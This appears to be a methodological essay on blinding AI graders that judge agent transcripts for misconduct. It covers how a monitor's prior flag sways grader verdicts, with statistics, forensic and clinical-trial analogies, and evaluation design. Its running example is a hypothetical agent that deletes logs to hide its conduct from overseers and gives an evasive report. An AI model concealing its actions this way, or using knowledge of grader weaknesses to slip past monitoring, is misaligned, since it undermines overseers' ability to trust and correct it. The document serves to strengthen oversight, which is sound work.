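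Name swaps don't detect a grader's preference for a writing style. A grader that is lenient towards apologetic reports will favour a model that apologises often, whether or not it recognises the model. Chae and colleagues tried to reduce such effects in their follow-up study by having one model, which wasn't among the graders, rewrite all 90 research proposals in a uniform style. That seems reasonable for judging ideas but risky for judging conduct. If an agent reports only "Done, 31 GB freed", it leaves out which directory it deleted, and a rewrite that made the report fuller or smoother could change how evasive it looks.

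### Blinding in clinical trials

Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge whether a treatment has worked. A surgeon knows who had the operation, so trials often use an assessor who took no part in the treatment and isn't told who received it. The assessor may read scans labelled with a code instead of the patient's group, or examine patients whose dressings hide whether there is a scar. Patients can still reveal their treatment in conversation, much as the operator reveals the flag, so trial staff may ask them not to mention it.

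*Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) compared blinded and unblinded assessors in 21 trials where both had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, usually one that called for some judgement. The paper expressed each treatment's effect as an odds ratio, the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded ones would typically find about 0.51, making a modest benefit look large.

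The size of that bias doesn't carry over to AI graders. Many of the assessors presumably hoped the treatment would work, and a language model has no comparable stake in whether an agent concealed something. The interval is also wide, so the average bias in trials could be much smaller or larger than 36%.

Researchers can test a trial's blinding by asking assessors to guess who received the treatment, but the answers are hard to interpret. If the treatment works, an assessor can guess correctly just by noticing who has recovered. The same difficulty arises if an evaluator asks a grader whether an earlier screen flagged a run. Any careful reader would guess that a run with deleted logs had been flagged, because it looks suspicious.

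An evaluator can avoid this problem by assigning the flags at random, which a trial can't do. The pipeline stores a flag for a random half of 200 test transcripts, wherever it normally keeps the screen's results, and the grader guesses which runs have one. The flags no longer depend on what the agents did, so the transcripts can't help the grader guess. If clearly more than 100 of the 200 guesses are correct, the flags are getting through the barrier.

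## What is lost when the grader does not know

A barrier that works perfectly also keeps out information that would have corrected some of the grader's mistakes.

### The corrections a barrier prevents

When Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 the supposed expert's note without any remedy, it corrected 30% of the verdicts it got wrong when grading blind. A barrier would have withheld the note and left all of those verdicts wrong.

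A panel of models sorted the corrections that all four graders made. In 33% of them, the grader ran a decisive check that it had skipped when blind. In 38%, it reinterpreted evidence it already had, and in the other 29%, it adopted the note's verdict without looking for new evidence. If those shares hold for Sonnet, the note would correct 30 of every 100 wrong verdicts: 10 through a decisive check, 11 through reinterpreting the same evidence and 9 through deference to the note.

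The nine cases don't count against a barrier, because anyone who has both the flag and the blind verdict can defer to the flag afterwards. The ten cases are a real loss, because if a blind grader never opens an archived page or a log file, comparing its verdict with the flag later won't reveal what the page or file contained.

A note can also make a search worse. A shallower search explained 23% of the harmful flips, while a better search explained 33% of the helpful ones. Brown and colleagues conclude from these percentages that the note tended, on balance, to encourage investigation. But the main experiment produced 730 harmful flips and only 477 helpful ones, so the percentages imply nearly equal numbers of worse and better searches, about 168 and 157. These counts are rough because the percentages come from a sample that included other kinds of verdict.

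An evaluator may be able to get some of the flag's benefit to the grader's search without showing the grader the flag. For example, if the screen often reports deleted logs, the evaluator can require the grader to check in every run whether the agent opened any log files before deleting them. Because this rule applies to both flagged and unflagged runs, it directs the grader to the evidence without revealing what the screen found.

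### Questions that one transcript can't answer

Some misconduct is visible only across many runs. Deleting a log directory once is weak evidence of concealment, but an agent might choose its own logs over an equally large cache in run after run. Suppose each transcript is 1.5 times as probable if the agent is concealing something as it is if the agent is innocent. A grader that reads one transcript should answer "no concealment" every time. Ten such transcripts together have a likelihood ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which would raise the probability of concealment from 2% to 54%. (This assumes that the agent conceals its actions in all ten runs or in none, and that the runs are otherwise unrelated.)

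To solve this, the evaluator has to give the grader all ten transcripts to judge as a single case. The grader then learns what the agent did each time, and the evaluator can still withhold other graders' conclusions. Showing the grader the agent's record wouldn't help, because the record contains the earlier verdicts, and all ten would be "no concealment".

Other questions depend on the operator's rules. If the operator copies all logs to a central server and lets agents clear the local ones, the deletion destroyed nothing. But if the operator forbids agents to touch logs, the deletion broke a rule even if the agent only wanted to free space. Alloula and colleagues give similar examples for chatbots, such as descriptions of violence that a journalist needs but a general-purpose assistant may have to refuse.

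An operator's policy is part of the grading rules, so an information barrier shouldn't hide it from the grader. But the grader won't see it if the evaluator accidentally leaves it off the list of approved fields.

### Whether graders use context when they should

Giving a grader the policy helps only if the grader applies it. Alloula and colleagues asked 13 judges whether users' requests were safe under a written policy, then asked again without it. Accuracy changed by at most about two percentage points. The judges were apparently applying a standard they had learned in training, which happened to match the written one.

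Alloula and colleagues then wrote two policies that departed from that standard. One treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other treated any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even in a request for neutral information. On 779 items in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new policies, but they changed only about 5%.

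The judges could follow an unusual rule when it didn't conflict with their training. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most of them classified every sports item correctly. They had more trouble with seriously harmful requests, which this policy counted as safe. The Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya misclassified 15% to 45% of these requests. Replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", and leaving out any mention of safety, more than doubled how often the judges changed their verdicts to fit the two altered policies. An evaluator with an unusual policy could try the same changes.

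Background facts had more effect than new definitions, at least when the judges needed them. For 194 English prompts about slang or events that appeared after July 2024, adding a short explanation raised the average F1 score by 0.06. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a judge catches most unsafe requests and rarely flags safe ones. The gain was 0.09 for GPT-OSS, while Qwen3 did slightly worse with the explanations. For items in other languages, explaining local terms gave no consistent benefit, probably because most judges already knew them.

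These results are a reason to expect less harm from blinding, because a grader that would have ignored the context loses little without it. They are also a reason not to choose a grader simply because it responds to context, since the judges that changed the most verdicts after a relevant explanation also tended to change the most after an irrelevant one. But irrelevant explanations didn't noticeably lower accuracy overall.

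Judges resisted a whole policy, yet a one-sentence note reversed many verdicts in Brown and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that the policies contradicted what the judges had learned about safety, whereas the note only made a claim about one run. If safety graders share both tendencies, they could ignore an operator's policy they should follow and defer to a mistaken flag they should check.

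### How accurate a flag has to be

Whether showing the grader a flag improves accuracy depends on four numbers: *a*, the share of blind verdicts that are correct; *q*, the share of flags that are correct, counting an all-clear as a flag; *h*, the share of correct verdicts that a wrong flag reverses; and *u*, the share of wrong verdicts that a correct flag fixes.

| Blind verdict | Flag | Share of cases | Effect of showing the flag |
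|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | *aq* | none |
| Correct | Wrong | *a*(1 − *q*) | a share *h* become wrong |
| Wrong | Correct | (1 − *a*)*q* | a share *u* become correct |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*) | none |

Subtracting the losses from the repairs gives the change in accuracy:

gain = *u*(1 − *a*)*q* − *ha*(1 − *q*)

Take a grader that is right 85% of the time when blind, with Sonnet's rates from the test of remedies (*h* = 0.18, *u* = 0.30):

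gain = 0.30 × 0.15 × *q* − 0.18 × 0.85 × (1 − *q*) = 0.198*q* − 0.153

The gain is positive only if *q* is above 0.153 / 0.198, or about 77%. The threshold is this high because for every 15 wrong verdicts that a correct flag could fix, there are 85 correct ones that a wrong flag could spoil. A flag that is right 90% of the time adds 2.5 percentage points, and one that is right 60% of the time subtracts 3.4.

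When the grader was warned against deferring to earlier reviews (the guard), the rates were 0.05 and 0.12, and the break-even point falls to about 70%. The guard also reduces the benefit of a good flag, to 1.2 points when the flag is right 90% of the time. This grader does better without the guard once the flag is right more than about 80% of the time.

Showing the grader a very accurate flag is still a poor way to use the flag. When the flag is right 90% of the time, the exposed grader reaches 87.5%, so the evaluator would do better to adopt the flag's verdict and skip the grader. The grader's judgment still adds something, because Sonnet deferred to the flag more readily when its own verdict was wrong. A flag can therefore help even if it is less accurate than the blind grader, which is right 85% of the time. If Sonnet had deferred equally often whether it was right or wrong, only a flag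 more than 85% accurate would have helped.

Brown and colleagues' main experiment gives different rates for Sonnet and also gives rates for three other graders. The next table shows how accurate a flag would have to be for each grader.

| Grader | Wrong blind verdicts that the note corrected | Break-even at the grader's own blind accuracy | Break-even at 85% blind accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 150 of 232 (65%) | 66% | 77% |
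| Sonnet 4.6 | 81 of 247 (33%) | 49% | 65% |
| Qwen3-235B | 126 of 273 (46%) | 57% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 of 289 (42%) | 62% | 79% |

The graders' blind accuracy was only 71% to 76%, so they had more mistakes to correct and could benefit from worse flags. Sonnet's average combines very different results, since it corrected 73 of its 103 wrong verdicts on other models' runs but only 8 of 144 on the two datasets where it was the agent. A flag may therefore do little to correct a grader that is judging its own model's work, although the datasets also differed in other ways.

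The calculation assumes that the flag and the grader make unrelated mistakes. But hard cases tend to mislead both, so a flag contradicts a wrong verdict less often than the formula implies, which makes showing the flag less useful at these rates. The calculation also assumes that a flag never changes a verdict it agrees with. The rates come from graders that read a confident note from an expert before judging whether an agent had finished its task.

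A screen's flag would probably change fewer verdicts than that note did, but the break-even point might stay the same, because it depends only on the ratio of *h* to *u* and on the grader's blind accuracy. If the harm and the help are both half as large, the flag still has to be just as accurate to be worth showing.

*q* also has to come from the runs in which the grader will see a flag. If the pipeline sends the grader only the runs the screen marked as concealment, *q* is the share of those runs that really contain concealment. That share can be very low when concealment is rare, even if the screen is right about most runs overall.

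### What a second opinion is worth

Showing the grader the flag has another drawback, which a gain in accuracy can hide. Suppose the screen and the grader each catch 80% of violations and wrongly flag 10% of innocent runs, and neither sees the other's verdict. If their mistakes are unrelated, 64% of violations and 1% of innocent runs get both flags. A violation is therefore 64 times as likely as an innocent run to get both, which is a likelihood ratio of 64.

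Now suppose that the grader sees the screen's flag first and changes its verdict at the rates of 0.18 and 0.30. Among the runs that the screen has flagged, the grader's own rates become:

violations flagged = 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.86

innocent runs flagged = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.18 = 0.262

The screen's flag alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.10 = 8, so the ratio for two flags is now 8 × 0.86 / 0.262, or about 26. The grader's agreement is weaker evidence because the grader now agrees with many more of the screen's mistaken flags.

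In 10,000 runs with 200 violations, two blind verdicts would both flag 128 violations and 98 innocent runs, so 57% of the runs with two flags would be violations. With the exposed grader, the numbers would be about 138 and 257, and only 35% would be violations. An evaluator who assumed the two flags were independent in the second case would be much too confident that a run was a violation.

Forensic scientists have had a similar argument. According to *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, some say that knowing the context of a case makes an examiner's decisions more accurate. The article describes Bill Thompson's reply, which used a probabilistic model to show that irrelevant context can lead examiners to accept weaker evidence of a match, markedly increasing the risk of convicting an innocent person. The exposed grader in the example changes in the same way. For every 100 violations the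 screen has flagged, it catches 6 more than it would blind, but for every 100 innocent runs, it wrongly flags 16 more.

In April 2024, an Oregon court applied this reasoning to a firearms case in which one examiner had verified another's conclusion while already knowing what it was. The court did not let the prosecution tell the jury about the verification. Dror (2025) describes the case in *Biased and Biasing*, a paper on how bias spreads through the justice system, and also warns that courts can count the same evidence twice. If a DNA analyst knows that an eyewitness has identified the suspect, the jury hears the identification once from the witness and again, indirectly, through the analyst's conclusion.

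A barrier doesn't guarantee a ratio of 64 either. If the blind grader wrongly flags 30% of the innocent runs that the screen wrongly flagged, instead of 10%, the ratio falls to about 21 even without any exposure. Using a different kind of model as the grader may reduce these shared mistakes.

### Recording the blind verdict first

Because what examiners know about a case can sway their judgment, forensic scientists developed a compromise that lets examiners use relevant information after they have formed an opinion without it. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints after learning that the suspect had supposedly confessed or had an alibi.

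A 2008 letter, *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed a remedy for DNA analysis, which Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues (2015) developed into linear sequential unmasking in *Context Management Toolbox*. The examiner analyses the crime-scene trace and states how confident they are in their conclusions before seeing the suspect's sample. After seeing it, they may revise the first analysis only within set limits. Curley, Munro and Dror (2022), in *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, add that examiners should document every change.

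The order matters because an examiner who has already seen the suspect's print may find its features in a smudged print from the scene. Dror reports that the FBI adopted a more linear approach partly because a review found this kind of circular reasoning behind its mistaken identification of a man named Mayfield.

In *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, Dror and Kukucka (2021) extended the method to expert decisions in general, because people can reach different decisions when they get the same information in a different order. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts using this version begin with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. Dror stresses that the aim is mainly to put information in the right order, not to withhold it.

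Blind-first grading applies the same idea to a language model. In the disk-space case, the grader reads the transcript and gives a verdict, a confidence level and its reasons, which software saves where the grader can't change them. The software then shows the grader the screen's flag as a claim to check, and the grader gives a second verdict, which is recorded beside the blind one.

The evaluator can ask for the exposed verdict in the same conversation or in a fresh call. In the same conversation, the grader can build on its earlier work, but its blind verdict stays in its context and may influence the new one. A fresh call avoids that and gives a cleaner measure of the flag's effect, though the grader has to read the whole transcript again.

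The limit on revisions carries over too. The evaluator can require the grader to support any change of verdict with evidence it hadn't examined before, such as a command showing that the agent opened the log files just before deleting them. Somebody can check whether that command exists. If the grader only reports that the same evidence now looks more suspicious, nobody can check that, and the flag may be the only reason the verdict changed.

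### Who should combine the verdicts

With both verdicts, an evaluator can separate runs that an exposed verdict alone would mix together. In the example with 10,000 runs, the screen flags 160 violations and 980 innocent runs. The table divides these flagged runs by the grader's two verdicts, assuming the grader gives the exposed verdict in a fresh call.

| Grader's verdicts | Violations | Innocent runs | Share that are violations |
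|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged both blind and exposed | 128 | 98 | 57% |
| Flagged only when exposed | 10 | 159 | 6% |
| Not flagged either time | 22 | 723 | 3% |

The exposed grader shouldn't decide what to do with these verdicts. Its exposed verdict combines the flag with its own reading, and nobody knows how much weight it gave to each. If that verdict becomes the final one, the blind verdict has no influence, and the money spent on the blind call is wasted. In the example, the grader would add 169 findings of misconduct to the ones it made blind, and 159 of the added findings would be false.

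Asking the grader to weigh its blind verdict fairly is unlikely to fix this. Brown and colleagues' graders often deferred to the expert after confirming facts that contradicted the note. The models that consulted a blinded copy of themselves sometimes overrode the copy's answer.

A rule that the evaluator sets in advance is better. The evaluator can measure how often the screen and the blind grader are wrong on cases with known answers, and then multiply their likelihood ratios. In the example, the screen's flag has a ratio of 8 and a blind "no" has a ratio of 0.20 / 0.90, or 0.22. Their product is about 1.8, which raises the probability of a violation from 2% to only 3.5%. If the grader then changes to "yes" after seeing the flag, the change has a ratio of 0.30 / 0.18, or about 1.7, and raises the probability to only 6%.

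No such rule can detect an exceptional discovery, such as a command that settles the question. A person should therefore read the runs in which the grader changed its verdict and cited new evidence. In the example, that is at most 169 runs, compared with 914 in which the screen and the blind grader disagreed. However, reading only those runs would leave out 22 of the 32 violations that the blind grader missed, because the grader didn't change its verdict on them.

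Dror recommends a similar division of labour for courts and laboratories. People who examine one piece of evidence should receive only what they need for that task, and someone else should combine the findings. He would also have one judge rule on admissibility and another preside over the trial, so that the trial judge never sees excluded evidence. The person who combines a grader's verdicts must eventually see the flag, but can read the transcript and form an opinion first.

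## How to design and check a blinded evaluation

An evaluator can decide what the grader will see before it grades anything, then test those decisions on transcripts with known answers. This order helps because someone who writes the prompt before deciding what belongs in it will be tempted to defend whatever it already contains.

### Write down the question

A blind grader can answer "Did the agent delete the logs to hide its conduct from its overseers?" from the run and the grading rules. "Was the screen right?" is unsuitable because answering it requires knowing what the screen reported. "How concerning is this run?" leaves open whether an earlier flag is itself a reason for concern.

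The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) also starts with this step in its *Best Practice* guide for outside evaluators. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, and to state what the definition leaves out, before they run anything. The guide mainly covers capability tests and excludes tests of how models tend to behave, so the disk-space case is outside its scope, but the advice applies to it just as well.

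The evaluator should also write down what the verdict is for and keep that note out of the grader's prompt. An evaluator who wants an independent check on the screen will withhold its flag from the grader. If the purpose is to follow up on the flag, the evaluator can ask a second question after the grader has answered the first: "Does the evidence confirm what the screen reported?"

### Sort every field

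Next, the evaluator prints the complete prompt from one real call, lists everything the grader's tools can open, and sorts each item as evidence or side information. Evidence is part of what happened or part of the rules for judging it. Everything else is side information. Some side information is disputed, because someone has a reason to want the grader to use it or because it is mixed with evidence. For the disk-space case, the result might look like this:

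| Item | Class | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's request, agent's commands and output, final report | Evidence | Keep |
| Operator's policy on deleting logs | Evidence | Keep with the grading rules |
| Target's name, batch tag, file name | Side information | Remove |
| Sentence about retraining or release | Side information | Remove |
| Screen's flag | Disputed | Withhold until the blind verdict is on record |
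| Target's past record | Disputed | Give to whoever combines the verdicts |
| Operator's remark to the agent that the monitor flagged it | Disputed | Keep, with an instruction |

A useful test of whether the grader needs an item is whether the agent's conduct had to respect it. By this test, the grader needs the operator's policy on logs but not the model's name. Kumar and colleagues built their blind condition by removing material that the grader would need by this test. In their revision loop, the blind judge saw worked arithmetic solutions without the problems, and responses without the instructions they were meant to follow. Doing the same in a real evaluation would hide information the grader needs to judge the case.

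The three positions differ mainly over the disputed rows, and a small pilot can inform the choice if it removes one disputed field at a time. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) reports an experiment that removed four fields together from a grader's feedback before another model reviewed it. The reviewer's reasoning changed, but the experiment can't show which field mattered. Three of the fields might have distracted the reviewer, while the fourth labeled the error as real and might have made the reviewer defer.

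### Remove, instruct, then grade

Software should assemble the prompt from the approved items, and the evaluator should then run the leak test with randomly assigned flags. *Value Probes* (2026) describes two further checks for audits in which an auditor model tries to bring out a named behaviour. In one, the evaluator replaces behaviour names, scenario identifiers and the auditor's instructions with neutral placeholders in a sample of transcripts, and the judge scores the sample again. A large change in the scores suggests the judge was using the replaced information.

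The other check removes everything the target did and keeps the set-up. In the disk-space case, the grader would receive the operator's request and the system prompt but none of the agent's turns. It should find no concealment, because there is no conduct to judge. If it still finds some, it is responding to the scenario's subject matter.

An instruction to disregard is only for information the evaluator couldn't remove. Adding one everywhere as a precaution can distort scores, since the warning that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested raised them even when there was nothing to disregard. Where one is needed, a suitable wording would be "If the conversation mentions an earlier review, that review may be mistaken; judge the agent's conduct from the transcript."

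The grader then judges each run in a separate call, and software saves the blind verdict before releasing anything.

### A check on 400 transcripts

In this invented example, an evaluator has 400 saved transcripts that the screen flagged for concealment, and people have labelled 80 of them as real concealment. The grader judges each transcript under four prompts, with and without the flag and with and without the instruction, for a total of 1,600 calls.

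Using saved transcripts keeps changes in the target's behaviour out of the comparison. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B flipped between refusing harmful requests and complying with them at a rate of 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. If the evaluator ran the target again for each prompt, that variation would look like an effect of the flag.

The table gives the share of transcripts in which the grader found concealment.

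| | Flag absent | Flag present | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 20% (80) | 27% (108) | 7 points |
| Instruction | 18% (72) | 21% (84) | 3 points |

The exposure effect is 7 points and the residual effect is 3, so the instruction removed a little over half of the flag's influence. Comparing only the last cell with the first would give 1 point, because the instruction lowers the rate by 2 points even without a flag:

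21 − 20 = (21 − 18) + (18 − 20) = 3 − 2 = 1

To find out whether the 3 points could be chance, the evaluator compares the two verdicts on each transcript. Suppose that with the instruction in both prompts, adding the flag changes 18 verdicts from "no concealment" to "concealment" and 6 the other way. The other 376 stay the same. If the flag had no effect, changes in the two directions should be about equally common. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

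(18 − 6)² / (18 + 6) = 144 / 24 = 6.0

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 1.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.014). The test uses an approximation that makes p slightly too small with so few changes, and an exact calculation gives p ≈ 0.023. Either way, the instruction probably didn't remove the whole effect. The 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 5.4 points, so the remaining effect could be negligible or most of the original 7 points.

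Pairing the verdicts makes a big difference here. An evaluator who treated 72 out of 400 and 84 out of 400 as unrelated samples would get p ≈ 0.28 and see no evidence of an effect. The number of transcripts matters too. With 100 transcripts and the same rates, about six verdicts would change, and even a five-to-one split wouldn't be significant.

The test assumes that the transcripts are independent. If the 400 runs came from only 20 scenarios, one odd scenario could account for most of the changes. In that case, the evaluator should calculate the interval by resampling whole scenarios, much as Kapetanovic and colleagues resampled tasks.

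Reading the grader's comments can't replace this comparison. In *Value Leakage* (2026), graders chose among mathematical proofs labelled with model names and didn't mention the labels in their visible commentary in any of 1,500 runs.

### Telling an effect from noise

Some of those 24 verdicts would have changed even if the evaluator had rerun the same prompt. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) studied this in aisev, the open-source evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software did not set a temperature for its grader, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the verdicts on the least stable item disagreed with each other up to about half the time.

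Setting the temperature to zero reduced the noise but didn't eliminate it. Tamba made 690 calls across two providers and found that the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed, even when the settings forced the model to take its most likely next word. Noise will be worst in borderline cases like these and the deleted logs, so the share that changed shouldn't be applied to all verdicts. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting.

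In the example, the evaluator repeats the prompt that has the instruction but no flag. Suppose that 14 of the 400 verdicts change, seven in each direction. Then:

flips beyond noise = 24 − 14 = 10, or 2.5% of transcripts

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) made the same subtraction in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, which tested whether rewording a safety policy changes a grader's verdicts. When the policy was reworded without changing its meaning, GPT-5.4-mini changed about 7.9% of its verdicts and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 8.5%. But when the prompts were identical, GPT-5.4-mini still changed 6.8% of its verdicts and DeepSeek-V3.2 5.0%. After subtraction, rewording accounted for 1.1 percentage points of GPT-5.4-mini's changes and 3.5 of DeepSeek-V3.2's.

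The subtraction can also hide an effect. A grader as noisy as GPT-5.4-mini would change about 27 of 400 verdicts on a repeat run, more than the 24 in the example, so the excess would be zero. A split of 18 to 6 would still suggest that the flag had an effect, because noise alone would tend to change verdicts equally often in each direction. An evaluator therefore needs both the excess and the split.

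Noise distorts averages less than individual verdicts. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of scores for one response rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the ranking of the responses hardly changed. The responses were easy to rank because they came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy, an advantage that a developer comparing two similar models wouldn't have.

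Three runs of each prompt seem to be enough to estimate overall rates. When Weng and colleagues increased the number of runs from three to six, their noise estimates changed by at most 0.4 points. They recommend six runs for identifying which individual verdicts are unstable. With repeated runs, the evaluator can also fit a mixed model, which statistically separates differences between transcripts from other variation. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that such models often give more precise estimates of uncertainty than current methods.

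### Why the labels must be blind too

Flip counts show that the flag changed verdicts, but not whether it improved them. In the example, comparing the 24 changed verdicts with the human labels might give the following breakdown.

| Change after the flag | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| To "concealment" (18) | 10 | 8 |
| To "no concealment" (6) | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Suppose that without the flag, the grader catches 56 of the 80 cases of concealment and wrongly marks 16 of the 320 innocent runs as concealment. With the flag, it catches 62 and wrongly marks 22. It is right on 360 of the 400 transcripts in both conditions, so an evaluator who reported only the 90% accuracy would conclude that the flag made no difference. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Shah and colleagues found a similar trade-off when a warning restored the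 catches their graders had been missing but also brought back the false alarms.

The evaluator should also report each rate with its denominator. Twelve harmful flips out of 360 correct verdicts is 3.3%, while twelve helpful flips out of 40 wrong verdicts is 30%. Some flips of each kind are noise, so the evaluator should also count both kinds in the repeat run.

All of this depends on the human labels, which can have the same bias. Suppose the people who labelled the transcripts had seen the screen's flags and followed them on the same eight innocent runs as the grader did. Those eight harmful flips would then count as helpful. The blind grader's measured accuracy would fall from 90% to 88%, and the exposed grader's would rise to 92%. The evaluator would conclude that showing the flag added four points, although the entire gain would come from mistakes that the labellers and the grader shared.

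The labellers should therefore receive the same evidence as the blind grader, but not its verdict, and they should answer the same question. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a model that was told which fact the researchers had altered labelled answers by whether they repeated it. The judges weren't told about the alteration and looked for any factual error, so a judge that found a different, genuine error could appear to have raised a false alarm.

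Two people should label each transcript independently, with a third deciding where they disagree. For a run as ambiguous as the deleted logs, "unclear" may be the right label, and forcing a choice would make the grader's accuracy look more certain than it is. The evaluator can report flips on clear and unclear runs separately. Weng and colleagues did this for flips that followed rewordings that kept the policy's meaning, and found that 18% to 43% of their four main graders' flips were on clear cases.

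### What to publish

An outsider who wants to judge a blinded evaluation needs to know what the grader received and how much the withheld information would have mattered. That requires at least:

- the exact text of one complete grading prompt, with the grader's version, settings and tools
- every field the evaluator withheld, with the reason, and who saw it later
- the results of the leak tests
- the exposure effect for each disputed field, and the residual effect wherever the evaluator used an instruction, with intervals
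- accuracy against blind human labels, harmful and helpful flips with their denominators, and the number of flips between identical runs
- the number of missing verdicts and how the evaluator treated them

Missing verdicts are easy to overlook. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that Claude, acting as the judge, refused to score two of the six safety questions in a Portuguese test, whatever the answer was. An average over the remaining four looks like a complete result unless the evaluator reports the refusals. The rate of missing verdicts can also differ between graders. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4.1 gave valid scores for all three conditions in every set, while 27.4% of Llama 3.2 3B's sets lacked at least one valid score.

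Gemini 3 Flash often returned output that Weng and colleagues' software couldn't read, so they report its excess flip rate as a range, from 7.6% with those cases left out to 26.6% with every one counted as a flip. The true rate depends on the verdicts the grader would have given in those cases.

They propose a standard form, the Judge Card, for publishing such results. It summarises whether a grader's verdicts stay the same when only the wording of a policy changes, whether they move in the right direction when the policy becomes more lenient, and how many of the changed verdicts occur on clear cases. The table compares the card's fields with what a blinded evaluation needs.

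| Information | In the Judge Card? |
|---|---|
| Grader's version, audit date, temperature and output format | Yes |
| Policy, benchmark and items used | Yes |
| Flips between identical runs | Yes |
| Unreadable verdicts | Yes, with a range |
| Complete grading prompt | Only the policy's identifier and the decoding settings |
| Withheld fields and leak tests | No |
| Exposure and residual effects | No |
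| Harmful and helpful flips | No |

The paper includes a test close to one for an exposure effect. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts before correction for noise. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts changed the most, with 16 going from safe to unsafe and 5 from unsafe to safe. The card has no line for this result, but an evaluator could easily add one.

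The card's summary score deserves less attention than its parts. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.54, which the card labels "fragile", even though rewording the prompt changed its verdicts no more often than repeating the same prompt did. It loses points because 31% of its flips, not 31% of all its verdicts, were on clear cases, and many of those flips may be ordinary noise.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader form with 45 questions, including who will use the results, whose values the criteria embed, what the prompt contains and what harm a wrong result could do. None of the questions covers what the evaluator kept from the grader. An evaluator could use both forms and add a page on the information barrier. Official standards are still being developed. NIST took comments on a draft guide until March 2026, and its call for comments, *Towards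 Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

### Common errors and how they show

Grading many cases in one long session saves money but lets each verdict depend on the other cases. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open-weight models grade the same items in different random batches of 25. On harmful comments and short exam answers, a new batch changed 11% to 22% of decisions, at least 6.5 percentage points more than trivial changes such as renaming the items. One correct exam answer passed when the model graded it alone and in one batch, but got only partial credit in two other batches. Agreement with human labels, measured by AUC, barely changed, so an accuracy check would have missed the problem.

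In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash's rating of each item in a batch depended on the rating it had just given. To detect this, an evaluator can shuffle the cases, grade them again, and see whether more verdicts change than when the cases are regraded in the same order. Voting over several shuffles doesn't fully solve the problem, because the majority verdict across 15 random batches still disagreed with one-at-a-time grading on 8.4% to 17.8% of decisions. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one per prompt. This keeps much of the saving from batching if the provider stores the shared instructions between calls.

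A flag left in a file name makes the exposure effect look smaller than it is. If the grader opens "run_0412_concealment" in the supposedly blind condition, both conditions contain the flag. In the 400-transcript example, the first cell might then be 27% instead of 20%, and the evaluator would report that the flag had no effect. An exposure effect near zero is therefore reassuring only if the leak tests found nothing. The evaluator can also give the files random names and see whether the blind rate falls.

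An instruction that names the fact to be ignored also causes trouble. "Ignore the screen's finding of concealment" reveals the finding to the grader even when the flag itself is absent. Both prompts with the instruction then contain the fact, so the residual effect shrinks towards zero while both verdicts stay biased. If adding the instruction raises the rate in the column without the flag from 20% to, say, 25%, the instruction is probably acting as a flag.

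Research on telling models not to mention something gives another reason to word instructions carefully. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that such an instruction can make the forbidden concept more accessible to the model, especially when a long distracting text follows. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a weaker result. A concept that a model had been told to suppress was easier to recover from its activations than one the prompt never mentioned, but generally no easier than one the prompt mentioned without that instruction. Neither paper measured verdicts, so they don't show how much harm careless wording would do.

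The last common error is to test a barrier or an instruction on one grader and then use another. Weng and colleagues compared which cases changed for each pair of graders. In every pair, fewer than a fifth of the cases that changed for either grader changed for both, so a pilot on one grader is a poor guide to where another will fail. Sensitivity also depends on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four main graders to rewording under one policy and the most sensitive under another. Kapetanovic and colleagues likewise advise testing each remedy on the intended model, task and workflow.

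A grader can also change even when the evaluator hasn't chosen a new one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) notes that the model names on its platform carried no date, so only regular tests on fixed examples could show that the version was the same. An evaluator can keep a few dozen labelled transcripts for this purpose and have the grader score them before each round.

If the results change with a new grader, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* recommends a response based on how they changed. If every score has shifted by the same amount, the evaluator can correct for it. If the ranking of the cases has changed, the new grader has to rescore the old cases. If the new grader no longer separates good cases from bad, the evaluator should not use its scores.
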